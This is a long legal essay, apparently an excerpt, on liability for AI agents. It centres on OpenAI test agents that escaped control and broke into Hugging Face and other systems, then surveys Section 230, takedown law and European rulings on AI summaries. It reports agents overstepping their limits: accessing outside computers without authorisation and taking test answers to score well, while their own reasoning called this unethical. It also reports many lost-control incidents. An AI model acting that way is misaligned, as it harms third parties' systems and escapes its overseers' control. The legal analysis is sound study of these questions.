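In an opinion piece quoted in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, Gabriel Weil wrote that OpenAI would have been liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face, but that "when an AI agent does it, the law treats it very differently". He was a little too confident about the employee, since an employer can argue that the employee was acting outside the scope of their job. But that argument would have been weak here because the agents were trying to do well on a task OpenAI had set.

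The difference matters most under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Its best-known ban covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information. The agents obtained information, but the law does not treat software as a person, and no public evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI intended the access.

To get round this problem, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, point to a clause covering a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". A company that deliberately switches off safeguards and tells a powerful model to exploit software flaws may be ignoring a known risk, which is a good argument that OpenAI was reckless. But "recklessly" in this clause applies to the damage, and the access must still be intentional.

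Their two precedents have the same weakness, which is that each defendant intended the act that caused the damage, if not the damage itself. In 1991 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a graduate student whose self-copying program had spread through university and military computers and crashed many of them. Morris had not meant to crash anything, but he had meant the program to enter other people's machines. In 2021 a federal court in Georgia allowed a hacking claim against Porsche over a software update that the company sent deliberately but that accidentally damaged a car's systems.

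A civil claim under the Act has the same gap, and the Act also rules out civil suits for negligent software design. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Attorney General to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers, but an executive order cannot remove a requirement that Congress wrote.

No court has decided how to measure intent when software breaks in by itself. On 5 August 2026 a federal appeals court held that Amazon was unlikely to win a claim under the Act against Perplexity, whose AI agents had covertly accessed Amazon customers' accounts. But Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* points out that those agents were acting for human users, so the ruling does not settle the Hugging Face question.

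Ryan Calo doubts that a criminal case would succeed. He told the news agency AFP that a company would have to be at least reckless, which he described as being "substantially certain the crime would occur". Lawyers would usually call that knowledge, since recklessness normally means consciously ignoring a serious risk. But even if a prosecutor could prove recklessness in the usual sense, the US federal statute does not punish reckless access. Nor does the basic offence in Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, which requires intent to gain access and knowledge that the access is unauthorised.

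### What does "knowingly" mean in California?

California's hacking law, section 502 of its Penal Code, is somewhat broader. It covers anyone who "knowingly" and without permission accesses a computer or causes somebody else's computer to be accessed. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), the non-profit that sued OpenAI in September, relies on this law. According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), LASST alleges that the agents themselves knowingly accessed Hugging Face, and also that OpenAI employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

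Some striking evidence supports the first account. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST cites a report by METR, a non-profit that studies AI systems, in which some agents' written reasoning described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". The same words in an employee's email would be strong evidence against OpenAI, because courts attribute people's knowledge to the companies they work for. But no American court is known to have treated a program's output as a company's knowledge. In *Quoine*, the Singaporean judges looked to a human programmer's state of mind because the software had none.

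The second account depends on what people at OpenAI knew before the attack. LASST alleges that the company took a compromised system offline on 5 July and resumed the tests two days later. In a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court defined willful blindness as believing that a fact is very probably true and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it. A California court applying a state statute might use a different definition, but it would probably still require more than inattention. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had got out. Which of the two it did could decide the case under the hacking law, because ignoring a sign may amount to willful blindness while missing one is only carelessness.

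The court would also have to decide which fact somebody needed to know. An engineer might have known that agents sometimes escape without knowing that one was inside Hugging Face.

### The defence that California abolished

California law bars OpenAI from arguing in its defence that its agents acted on their own. Under AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, when a plaintiff alleges that AI caused harm, a defendant who developed, modified or used the AI may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm". LASST points out that OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer.

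AB 316 does little more than fill a gap in existing law. Defendants may still raise other defences, present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and argue that others share the fault. OpenAI, for instance, could try to show that weak security at Hugging Face contributed to the intrusion.

The statute therefore helps LASST less than the headlines suggest. It creates no new claim, so a plaintiff must still prove every element of an existing one. The hacking law requires proof of knowledge. When OpenAI says that nobody there knew about the attack, it is denying an element LASST has to prove, so it does not need the abolished defence.

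Foreseeability will cause more trouble. Defendants can no longer argue that "our agent decided to do it," but they can still argue that "no careful company could have expected an agent to do it," and a good lawyer can recast most of the first argument as the second. Judges will have to explain the difference to juries. A sensible rule would let the defendant describe what it could have predicted about its agents, but would not treat an agent's choice as if a stranger had intervened.

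It is also unclear how many defendants would have won with the argument that AB 316 abolished. The law firm Jones Walker thinks autonomy is unlikely to be a complete defense even without the statute, partly because of the Air Canada chatbot ruling. AB 316 may mainly be a precaution against a bad court decision. If the physiotherapist lived in California, it would stop the freight company from blaming its agent, but she would still have to show that the company had been careless.

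### Negligence, and the problem of Hugging Face's loss

Negligence fits much better because it does not require anyone at OpenAI to have intended or known about the attack. OpenAI argued in the Florida shooting case that it had no duty to control a third party, but that argument would not help it here.

Plaintiffs could probably show foreseeability too. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI has been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* adds that OpenAI co-authored a paper predicting exactly this behaviour. Calo thinks the first company to face such a suit could rely on the lack of precedent but later ones could not. That seems generous to OpenAI if the allegations are right, because OpenAI could not easily call the attack unimaginable after publishing a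 prediction of it.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that LASST's complaint lists a May attack on RubyGems, a service for sharing software packages. But the attack came to light only after July. If OpenAI did not know about it at the time, the attack is better evidence of the quality of OpenAI's monitoring than of what the company expected.

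*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's public reply to Bonta. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the state seemed to be singling out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. This would be a risky defence to negligence. In 1932 Learned Hand held the owners of two tugboats liable for losses in a storm because the boats had no working radios to receive weather reports, even though most tugs carried none. He thought a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a precaution. The problem was also foreseeable if every lab had identified it before July.

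Hugging Face would find it harder to prove a loss that the law compensates. The stolen test answers had little value to anyone outside the AI industry, and the company said the intrusion had affected no customer-facing models, datasets or applications apart from the five datasets. Hugging Face's main loss was probably the time its staff spent investigating and repairing the damage. If a court treated that loss as purely financial, the economic loss rule could defeat the claim.

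California's hacking law addresses this problem by letting the owner of a computer recover reasonable spending on checking whether an intruder altered or deleted anything. But a claim under that law requires proof of knowledge, which a negligence claim does not. Hugging Face could plead both, as plaintiffs usually do, and still lose the hacking claim if it can't prove knowledge and the negligence claim if a court decides that the cost of the investigation isn't recoverable.

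### Could Hugging Face avoid proving fault?

Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that American law already has a rule for deciding who should pay. He would apply the strict liability that covers blasting, because he thinks advanced AI creates some risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove. Judges could do this without a new statute.

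The ultrahazardous-activity doctrine is hard to apply here for two reasons. First, the American Law Institute's current summary of it requires a highly significant risk of physical harm, and Hugging Face suffered no physical harm. A plaintiff would have to argue that testing such agents endangers hospitals and power stations, though this intrusion reached neither, and then persuade the court to compensate a non-physical harm. Second, the doctrine covers only dangers that remain when everybody takes reasonable care. Bonta alleges that OpenAI was testing dangerous models "without proper oversight", but evidence that ordinary care would have contained the agents would weaken the case for calling the activity ultrahazardous.

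Product liability is a poor fit because it applies to companies that sell or otherwise distribute products, and OpenAI was running the models for its own tests. According to Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a "more capable pre-release model". Even if customers could already buy one of them, they would not have received the version OpenAI was testing, which had reduced safeguards. Similarly, if a carmaker's prototype leaves the test track and hits a pedestrian, a court can hold the carmaker liable for careless testing without asking whether the prototype was a defective product.

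The Pennsylvania Attorney General's statement *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI "released" an experimental model. If OpenAI had released it to customers, a product liability claim would be viable, but the other accounts describe internal tests.

The gap is significant because a rule that applies only once a product reaches the market does not cover harm done during development. A company's most capable models are usually those it has not yet released.

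### A lawsuit by a bystander

LASST filed its suit in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. According to CNBC, as cited by Constantin, it appeared to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems. Only owners and lessees of the computers or data involved can sue under section 502, the hacking law, and the agents had not touched LASST's computers. LASST therefore used California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A plaintiff can base an "unlawful" claim on a breach of another statute, and LASST bases its claim on section 502. LASST argues separately that it is unfair for OpenAI to make outsiders bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions.

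Private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property themselves. According to Bot Mutiny, LASST says that explaining the intrusion to officials, campaigners and the public took dozens of staff hours that would have gone to other work. This argument has some support in a 2023 California Supreme Court decision, which let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna because the association had spent staff time responding to an Aetna policy. The court required the work to be independent of the lawsuit, so that nobody could create standing by preparing to sue. LASST has given three briefings, and OpenAI will probably argue that briefing people about AI incidents is LASST's normal work and that the intrusion diverted nobody from it.

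LASST is asking for attorneys' fees and injunctions but no damages. One injunction would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation, including through agents. That wording has the same weakness as the hacking claim. If nobody at OpenAI knew about the July attack while it was going on, a similar attack might not breach the order. Another proposed order would forbid knowingly using an unfair practice that threatens serious public harm. It would be more useful because OpenAI knows how it runs its tests, but a judge would have to make it much more specific before threatening anyone with contempt of court.

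Pusateri called the intrusion "a serious incident" but said the suit was "completely without merit".

### A lawsuit by the state

The attorney general does not have to show any loss of his own. Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in the same court on 16 November 2026, under the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about its precautions. He also alleges that the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reported that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

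The figure of 80 incidents proves little without a breakdown of where and when they happened. An incident in which an agent entered a stranger's computer matters far more to the public than one that stayed inside OpenAI. Incidents before July would help to show that OpenAI had been warned, while later ones could show only that the danger continued.

Bonta wants orders to end the alleged practices and the nuisance, restitution, the surrender of any profits from the violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would be

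80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which OpenAI would hardly notice. But the deception claim could produce a much larger number. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, with the violations counted by individual deceptive communications. If 100,000 misleading messages about safety had reached Californians, the maximum would be $250 million for one defendant. The larger financial threat to OpenAI may therefore come from what it told people about its testing, and not from what its agents did. None of the penalty money would go to Hugging Face.

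Public nuisance is the more ambitious claim. It covers interference with rights shared by a community or a substantial number of people, such as the use of a road or a river. Courts have disagreed about how far it extends. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against three companies that had promoted lead paint for home interiors while knowing it was dangerous. The companies later settled for $305 million. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid award against Johnson & Johnson because it thought nuisance law was ill-suited to claims over a lawful product.

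The lead paint case helps Bonta because the court considered what the companies knew about the hazard and did not require that they intended to poison anybody. On that approach he can rely on OpenAI's knowledge of its models' general behaviour, which is far easier to prove than knowledge of one attack. His argument about the shared right is weaker, because the agents entered the systems of particular companies and governments, and a series of private injuries does not automatically become a public one. Bonta answers that any service relying on a computer or an internet connection could be at risk next time. A judge who accepts this will have to explain why the same reasoning doesn't make every company that sells insecure software liable for nuisance.

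If he wins, though, an abatement order would suit the problem well. The court could require specific changes to testing before anyone else is harmed, so a very old tort would achieve some of what advance regulation is meant to do. But judges are not experts in testing AI models, and an order against OpenAI would not bind its competitors.

Florida had already brought a similar combination of claims against OpenAI in June 2026, mostly over ChatGPT's effects on users. Its suit included counts of unfair trade practices, negligence, product liability and public nuisance, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*. In September the state asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight.

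OpenAI told the Associated Press that since the intrusion it had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working with Bonta's office. No ruling on the merits of either California suit had been reported by early December 2026.

### Why the victim did not sue

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said his company would not take legal action "at this time". He had earlier praised OpenAI's help with the investigation, and he later urged lawmakers to consider a legal framework for this new kind of risk. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, called Hugging Face "the obvious potential plaintiff" and told WIRED that there were "structural reasons" for its inaction, though he did not explain them in his published remarks.

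Hugging Face had some likely reasons not to sue. It provides a platform for the AI industry and needs good relations with the companies in it. A lawsuit would also force it to hand over details of its own security. Its provable losses may have been small compared with what it hoped to get by asking. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that Delangue asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power and a full record of what the agents had done. OpenAI had agreed to neither when that report appeared.

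Delangue could still change his mind and have Hugging Face sue, since a victim has two years to do so under the federal Act and three under the California hacking law. But the incident is a warning for anyone who expects private lawsuits to discipline AI companies, because Hugging Face was a well-funded technology company that knew who had attacked it and still preferred to negotiate.

Other victims may never learn of an intrusion. Anthropic disclosed in July that its own models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. Two of the three had not noticed until Anthropic reviewed its records, according to Cohen and her colleagues. A victim that has not noticed an intrusion can sue only if the developer discloses it.

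### Getting hold of the evidence

LASST built much of its complaint from two reports published on 26 August, one by OpenAI and one by METR. Without them it would have had little to plead. But OpenAI had some control over both. Fortune (2026) reported criticism that OpenAI had given METR and another outside reviewer, Redwood, only six days at its offices and had limited their review to the attack on Hugging Face.

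State investigators have stronger powers than private plaintiffs. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, and more than a dozen states asked OpenAI to preserve documents. Bonta's office served its own subpoena on 30 September. He alleges that OpenAI answered with "a smattering" of public information, some blog posts and redacted messages. His office still obtained the count of more than 80 incidents, which a private plaintiff probably could not have learned before filing a suit. If the two cases survive motions to dismiss, both sides will be able to demand documents and question witnesses under oath.

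Plaintiffs may not need to explain why the model behaved as it did. Anat Lior told Axios that courts "need not always pierce the black box" (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026). If a self-driving car runs a red light, she said, a court can reasonably infer fault from that alone. The inference is weaker for an experimental model, because nobody yet knows how often a careful developer's agents escape. It would still pressure OpenAI to produce records showing it had been careful.

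Cohen and her colleagues advise companies to record every decision to reduce a safeguard, including the risks they considered and who approved it. They intend these records as a defence against claims of recklessness, but investigators could also use them to identify who approved each decision.

### Is Weil right that nobody could be liable?

Weil had at times sounded less pessimistic than in his warning that "no one could be liable under current law". *Liability for AI Harms*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode with him, presents liability law as able to adapt to new technologies without new legislation. The two positions are compatible if he thinks judges could extend the law but have not yet done so.

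The warning is too strong for the Hugging Face case. If Bonta's allegations are true, OpenAI was careless about a danger it had foreseen and misled the public about its precautions. Negligence and unfair competition law can both deal with that, whatever a court decides about the agents' intent. But these claims concern the company's own conduct. Weil is right that nobody is automatically liable for the break-in itself, whereas an employer usually would be if an employee had committed it.

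The difference matters when the developer has behaved well. Suppose OpenAI had taken every reasonable precaution, told the public the truth about its tests, and had no warning. Its agents break into Hugging Face anyway, and Hugging Face spends $2 million investigating. Claims under both hacking laws fail because nobody intended or knew about the access. Negligence fails because nobody was careless, and AB 316 doesn't help Hugging Face because OpenAI doesn't need the defence it abolishes. Unless a judge accepts Porcaro's argument about ultrahazardous activity, Hugging Face bears the whole loss. If a human employee had done the same thing to advance the same task, OpenAI would probably have had to pay the $2 million.

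So Weil has identified a real gap, though these facts illustrate it poorly. The gap will matter less often if courts define reasonable care strictly. If they decide that a careful developer does not test such agents until it can contain them, few escapes will happen without negligence.

Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, worries about agents that have no owner. Every claim against OpenAI depends on a company having run the tests, and an agent that paid for its own computing power might have no company running it. Even then, somebody would have trained the model and somebody would be renting it the computers, so a victim would have at least two companies to investigate before concluding that there was no one to sue.

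## What happened when the internet got its own liability rules?

OpenAI has to defend the Hugging Face lawsuits under rules that mostly predate AI agents. American internet companies were in a similar position until 1996, when Congress gave them their own immunity. By then judges had decided only two notable cases on whether an online service is liable for what its users write.

### Newspaper or newsstand?

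Defamation law treats publishers and distributors differently. A newspaper is liable for a libellous letter it prints, because an editor chose to print it. A newsstand can't read everything it sells, so it is liable only if it knew or had reason to know about the libel.

In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal judge in New York decided that an online service was like a newsstand. CompuServe gave subscribers access to *Rumorville*, a daily newsletter of media gossip, and the people behind a competing newsletter sued CompuServe over what *Rumorville* had written about them. An outside firm ran that part of the service, and CompuServe had no chance to read each issue before subscribers did. The plaintiffs didn't show that CompuServe knew about the statements, so the company won without a trial.

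Prodigy, a rival service, sold itself to families. It screened messages for offensive words, published guidelines and appointed "board leaders" who could delete posts. In 1994 an anonymous user wrote on its finance board that a brokerage, Stratton Oakmont, had committed fraud in a share offering. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York trial court held that Prodigy was a publisher because it controlled what appeared on its boards. (The brokerage really was crooked. Its founder later went to prison, and his memoir became the film *The Wolf of Wall Street*.)

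Together, the two rulings discouraged moderation. A service that deleted 95 of every 100 libels could be liable for the five it missed, while one that deleted nothing would be liable only for libels it knew or should have known about.

But the *Prodigy* decision bound no other court. In 1999 New York's highest court treated the same company more leniently, without relying on the new federal statute. Judges might therefore have fixed the problem themselves within a few years, which gives some support to Easterbrook's case for patience.

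### Section 230

In 1996, Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Christopher Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, had written. Under its key sentence, as Schneier quotes it, no provider or user of an online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. A second provision protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. The immunity does not cover federal crimes or intellectual property, and a victim can still sue whoever wrote the post.

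This looks like a gap-filling statute, since it reverses one bad ruling. A federal appeals court greatly expanded its scope in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). Days after the Oklahoma City bombing in April 1995, somebody posted an advertisement on AOL for T-shirts joking about the attack and told buyers to call "Ken" at Kenneth Zeran's home number in Seattle. Zeran had nothing to do with it. At worst, he received an abusive call about every two minutes. AOL deleted the first advertisement, but more appeared, and nobody ever identified the author.

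Zeran argued that AOL was at least a distributor and knew about the posts because he had told it. The court answered that a distributor is one kind of publisher, so Section 230 protected AOL even after his complaints. The court reasoned that if a complaint created liability, a service would have to investigate each one quickly, and its safest choice would be to delete whatever anyone complained about. Most other courts followed this reading. The statute's wording did not require it, because Congress could have abolished publisher liability and kept the newsstand rule.

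### The copyright version

The court's prediction about complaints soon got a test. Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protects a host from damages for its users' copyright infringement, but only on conditions. The host must not know about the infringement, must act promptly once it does, and must have a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. The procedure works like this:

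1. The copyright owner sends a notice that identifies the work and the infringing material, and states a good-faith belief that the use is unlawful.
2. The host removes the material promptly and tells the user.
3. The user may send a counter-notice, stating under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake.
4. The host restores the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the owner has sued the user by then.

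In 2007 Stephanie Lenz posted a 29-second video of her toddler dancing to a Prince song. YouTube took the video down after Universal Music sent a notice, and restored it about six weeks later, after Lenz sent a counter-notice. A federal appeals court decided in 2015 that a copyright owner must consider whether a use is lawful before sending a notice. But an honest belief that the use is unlawful is enough, even if it is wrong, so senders run little risk.

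In a 2016 study, Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield measured errors in copyright removal requests. They took a random sample from more than 108 million requests, nearly all of them sent to Google's web search. In about 4.2% of the sample, the targeted material plainly did not match the copyrighted work. If the sample was representative, that is about 4.5 million requests in the full set. Another 28% or so were of questionable validity, for example because the sender might have overlooked a lawful use. The restoration procedure covers hosted material, not search links, so most people whose pages were targeted had no formal way to object.

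The *Zeran* court was therefore right that liability after notice leads to wrongful removals, but its rule harmed Zeran. Moreover, the study examined automated copyright notices, which companies send by the million. Private people with complaints like Zeran's would presumably send far fewer.

An immunity also matters less when the underlying liability is narrow, because a company that would win under ordinary copyright law has less need of section 512. In 2026 the Supreme Court sided with Cox, a broadband provider that lower courts had held liable for its customers' filesharing (Techdirt, *With Cox V. Sony The Supreme Court Provides Yet Another Internet-Protecting Decision*, 2026).

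### Trespass by email

While Congress wrote immunities, judges extended trespass to chattels, an old tort that covers interference with other people's movable property. In 1997 a federal court in Ohio applied it to a company that sent spam through CompuServe's computers. Lessig later suggested the tort as one remedy.

*Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) limited the use of trespass law against unwanted email. Kourosh Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six emails criticising the company to as many as 35,000 of its employees over nearly two years. Intel sued him for trespassing on its computers. The California Supreme Court ruled for Hamidi, four to three, because the emails had neither damaged the computers nor slowed them down. The court held that the time employees spent reading the emails was not an injury to the computers.

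The physiotherapist could say that her records are gone, which is much closer to damage. But this tort also requires intentional interference, and nobody at the freight company meant to touch her folder.

Within about six years, judges had applied the old law to spam and drawn a sensible boundary, though only by a one-vote majority. Congress passed a national spam law anyway later in 2003. It displaced a stricter California ban that had not yet taken effect, and Teachout expects AI companies to seek the same kind of preemption.

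### Product design brings negligence back

For two decades Section 230 ended most suits against online services early, even when plaintiffs objected to the services' design. Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend impersonated him on the dating app Grindr and sent about 1,100 men to his home and workplace. Herrick complained to the company roughly 100 times, then sued it, claiming the app was a defective product with no effective way to stop such abuse. In 2019 a federal appeals court in New York dismissed the case.

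Two years later, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reached the opposite result in *Lemmon v. Snap*. Three young men had died in Wisconsin when their car hit a tree at more than 100 miles an hour. Shortly before the crash, one of them had opened a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed over a photo. Their parents alleged that users believed the app would reward them for reaching 100. The court held that the parents were suing Snap as the designer of a product, not as the publisher of anyone's message. Snap could have removed the filter without reading or deleting any posts.

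Plaintiffs' lawyers then built a much larger campaign on this distinction. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. Her lawyers had focused on features such as autoplay. The jury awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million to punish the companies, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). A New Mexico jury had found against Meta the day before, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026).

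Meta replied that Section 230 should defeat the claim because Kaley was addicted to other people's content, not to the platform (Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). This has some force, because autoplay would harm nobody without content to play. But a speed filter would also be harmless without a car, and it doesn't follow that its designer has no responsibility for the combination. The trial judge refused the companies a new trial in June, and both filed notices of appeal in July.

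On 10 August the Ninth Circuit ruled that it had no power to hear Meta's pretrial appeal against a refusal to apply Section 230, because the section "merely provides a defense to liability—not immunity from suit" (opinion published by FindLaw). This procedural ruling may matter more than the verdict. It let about 2,400 lawsuits continue without deciding whether Section 230 covers product design, according to The Next Web's *The Ninth Circuit let 2,400 addiction lawsuits proceed without touching Section 230* (2026).

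If all 2,400 plaintiffs won what Kaley did, the total would be

2,400 × $6 million = $14.4 billion.

Many would win less or nothing, but the sum shows why a $6 million verdict worried companies of this size. On 26 August Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen its protections for children, to settle claims by 47 states and end a trial that had just begun (PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026)).

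### Did the immunity build the internet?

Supporters of Section 230 say its main benefit is getting bad cases dismissed as early as possible. Mike Masnick makes this argument in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026). Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, adds that Meta can afford long lawsuits but smaller hosts can't, and that smaller hosts will delete lawful posts to avoid them.

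Litigation costs can endanger a company even when the law protects it from liability. The video site Veoh is a good example, although its case concerned copyright. Universal Music sued it in 2007. Veoh won under section 512 in 2009 but filed for bankruptcy a few months later, blaming the cost of the litigation. It won again on appeal in 2011, when little of the company was left.

Some statistical evidence also indicates that investors care about legal risk. In a study supported by a technology trade association, the economist Josh Lerner estimated the effect of a 2008 ruling that made remote storage of television recordings safer under copyright law. Using Europe as the comparison, he found that the ruling led to between $728 million and $1.3 billion of extra investment in American cloud computing companies over two and a half years. Because the ruling narrowed liability instead of granting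 immunity, the study suggests that clear law attracts investment, but not that the law has to be as generous as *Zeran* made it.

YouTube became enormous even though its greatest legal danger was copyright, where section 512 gave it only conditional immunity. Its success is evidence that growth doesn't require full immunity. International comparisons don't settle the question either. Techdirt's *intermediary liability* page quotes an *Economist* article that blames decades of over-regulation for Europe's dependence on American technology. But the article concerns regulation of the whole economy, and Europe has had its own immunity for hosts since 2000. American companies also had more venture capital and a huge market in one language.

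The harm on the other side is real, but nobody has measured it well. Herrick and Zeran got nothing. On the day of the Los Angeles verdict, Eslinger (2026) reported in *Meta Gets Class Suit Over Scam Investment Ads Axed, For Now* that a federal judge in California had dismissed a proposed class action under Section 230. The suit concerned fraudulent investment advertisements on Meta's platforms, and the plaintiffs had not alleged that Meta helped create them. A case that ends this early produces no evidence about what the company knew or what a precaution would have cost. An immunity that works as intended therefore keeps most of the information needed to judge it from coming out.

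### Europe's conditional immunity

The EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000 resembles Section 512 more than Section 230. A host is not liable for illegal material its users post if it doesn't know about the material and removes it promptly after finding out. The rule covers all kinds of illegal material, including libel and copyright infringement. Governments may not require hosts to monitor all their users, but courts can order a host to stop a particular violation.

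The directive left most of the procedure to member states. It also raised the *Prodigy* problem again, since a host that looked for illegal posts might acquire the knowledge that made it liable. The Digital Services Act of 2022 kept the immunity and addressed both points. A host no longer loses its protection merely because it searches voluntarily. Hosts must accept complaints through a simple electronic system and give reasons when they remove content, and users of most platforms can challenge the decision. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks their services create, reduce them and pay for independent audits. The European Commission can fine those platforms up to 6% of worldwide turnover, and in December 2025 it imposed its first fine under the Act, €120 million on X.

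Europe added advance regulation to a conditional immunity, while the US kept a broad immunity and now lets juries work around it. Zeran would have had a stronger claim under the European rule, because AOL knew about the posts. That rule also puts lawful posts at greater risk of removal after a false complaint, although the Digital Services Act now gives affected users an explanation and a way to appeal.

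### Who is the author of an AI summary?

Section 230 protects an online service from liability only for information that comes from another provider. The statute defines a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit applied this definition to Roommates.com, which required people looking for a flatmate to answer questions about their sex and sexual orientation. The site had helped develop the allegedly discriminatory part of each profile, so it lost its immunity for that part.

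By this test, a chatbot that invents an accusation has almost certainly created the statement, and its developer should have no immunity. A tool that displays somebody's post word for word should have the same immunity as an ordinary search engine. The difficult case is an AI that accurately paraphrases a false article, because the developer's system generated the wording but the falsehood came from someone else.

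No American appeals court appears to have settled whether Section 230 covers what a chatbot writes. In the Florida State University shooting case, the family's lawyers expected OpenAI to rely on Section 230 and argued in advance that ChatGPT is a product that creates its own information (Brown, 2026, *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*). OpenAI has since argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow has also had to answer a free speech defence (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

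A German court has given an answer, at least for now. In a judgment dated 28 May and widely reported in June, Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google to stop repeating false claims about two publishing companies. In January, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to searches for one of them. Anyone who ran that search got an AI summary that began "Yes" and described dubious business practices. The summary linked the publishers to unrelated firms, and the first source it cited did not mention the publishers.

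German courts had long required search engines to act only after notice of an obvious violation, because nobody could use the internet without search. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the judges gave three main reasons for treating Google's AI summaries differently. The summaries used their own words and structure, they contained claims that appeared in none of the sources, and the publishers would otherwise have had nobody to sue, since the websites Google cited had never made the false statements. The judges also thought that people could manage well with a list of links, and that Google could check a summary against its sources. The exemption in the Digital Services Act failed for the same basic reason, that Google was no longer merely hosting somebody else's material.

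The ruling is narrower than the headlines implied. It is an interim order with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation, and it awards no damages. Google says it will appeal, Security Management reported. Four days later a Berlin court found that Google was not itself using a perfume maker's trademarks when its AI summaries pointed to cheaper imitations. That summary largely stayed within the search results and linked each statement to one, according to SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026). The two decisions fit together reasonably well if authorship depends on how much the AI adds. Germany's highest civil court may soon have to decide, because a related case from Hamm can go there, as noted by Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*

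Schneier estimates that there are about 16,000 wrong summaries a second, by multiplying more than 5 trillion searches a year by an error rate of about 10%. This assumes that every search produces a summary. If only one in five did, the figure would be about 3,200, and most of those errors would defame nobody. Google still could not have people check every summary, so strict liability for each error would probably mean fewer summaries about named people and companies.

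### Would a similar immunity suit AI agents?

Congress wrote Section 230 for bulletin boards, and thirty years later it protects some of the largest companies in the world. Congress has substantially narrowed the immunity only once, in 2018, with an exception for sex trafficking. Craigslist closed its personal advertisements within days of the Senate's vote. The Government Accountability Office found that, by March 2021, federal prosecutors had used the criminal offence created by the 2018 law once. Industries that grow up under an immunity will fight to keep it, and even a narrow exception can affect much more than its target.

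Early immunity also kept judges from learning what care to expect of online services. In the late 1990s, American courts could have decided what a careful service does when somebody reports an impostor. Juries did not begin to consider what a careful social media company does until 2026, after a generation had grown up with the products. If Congress gave developers of AI agents the same protection now, no court would decide whether the freight company's agent should have had a recoverable bin. An immunity that expires after a few years, or that only companies with certain safeguards can claim, would do less damage if it turned out to be a mistake.

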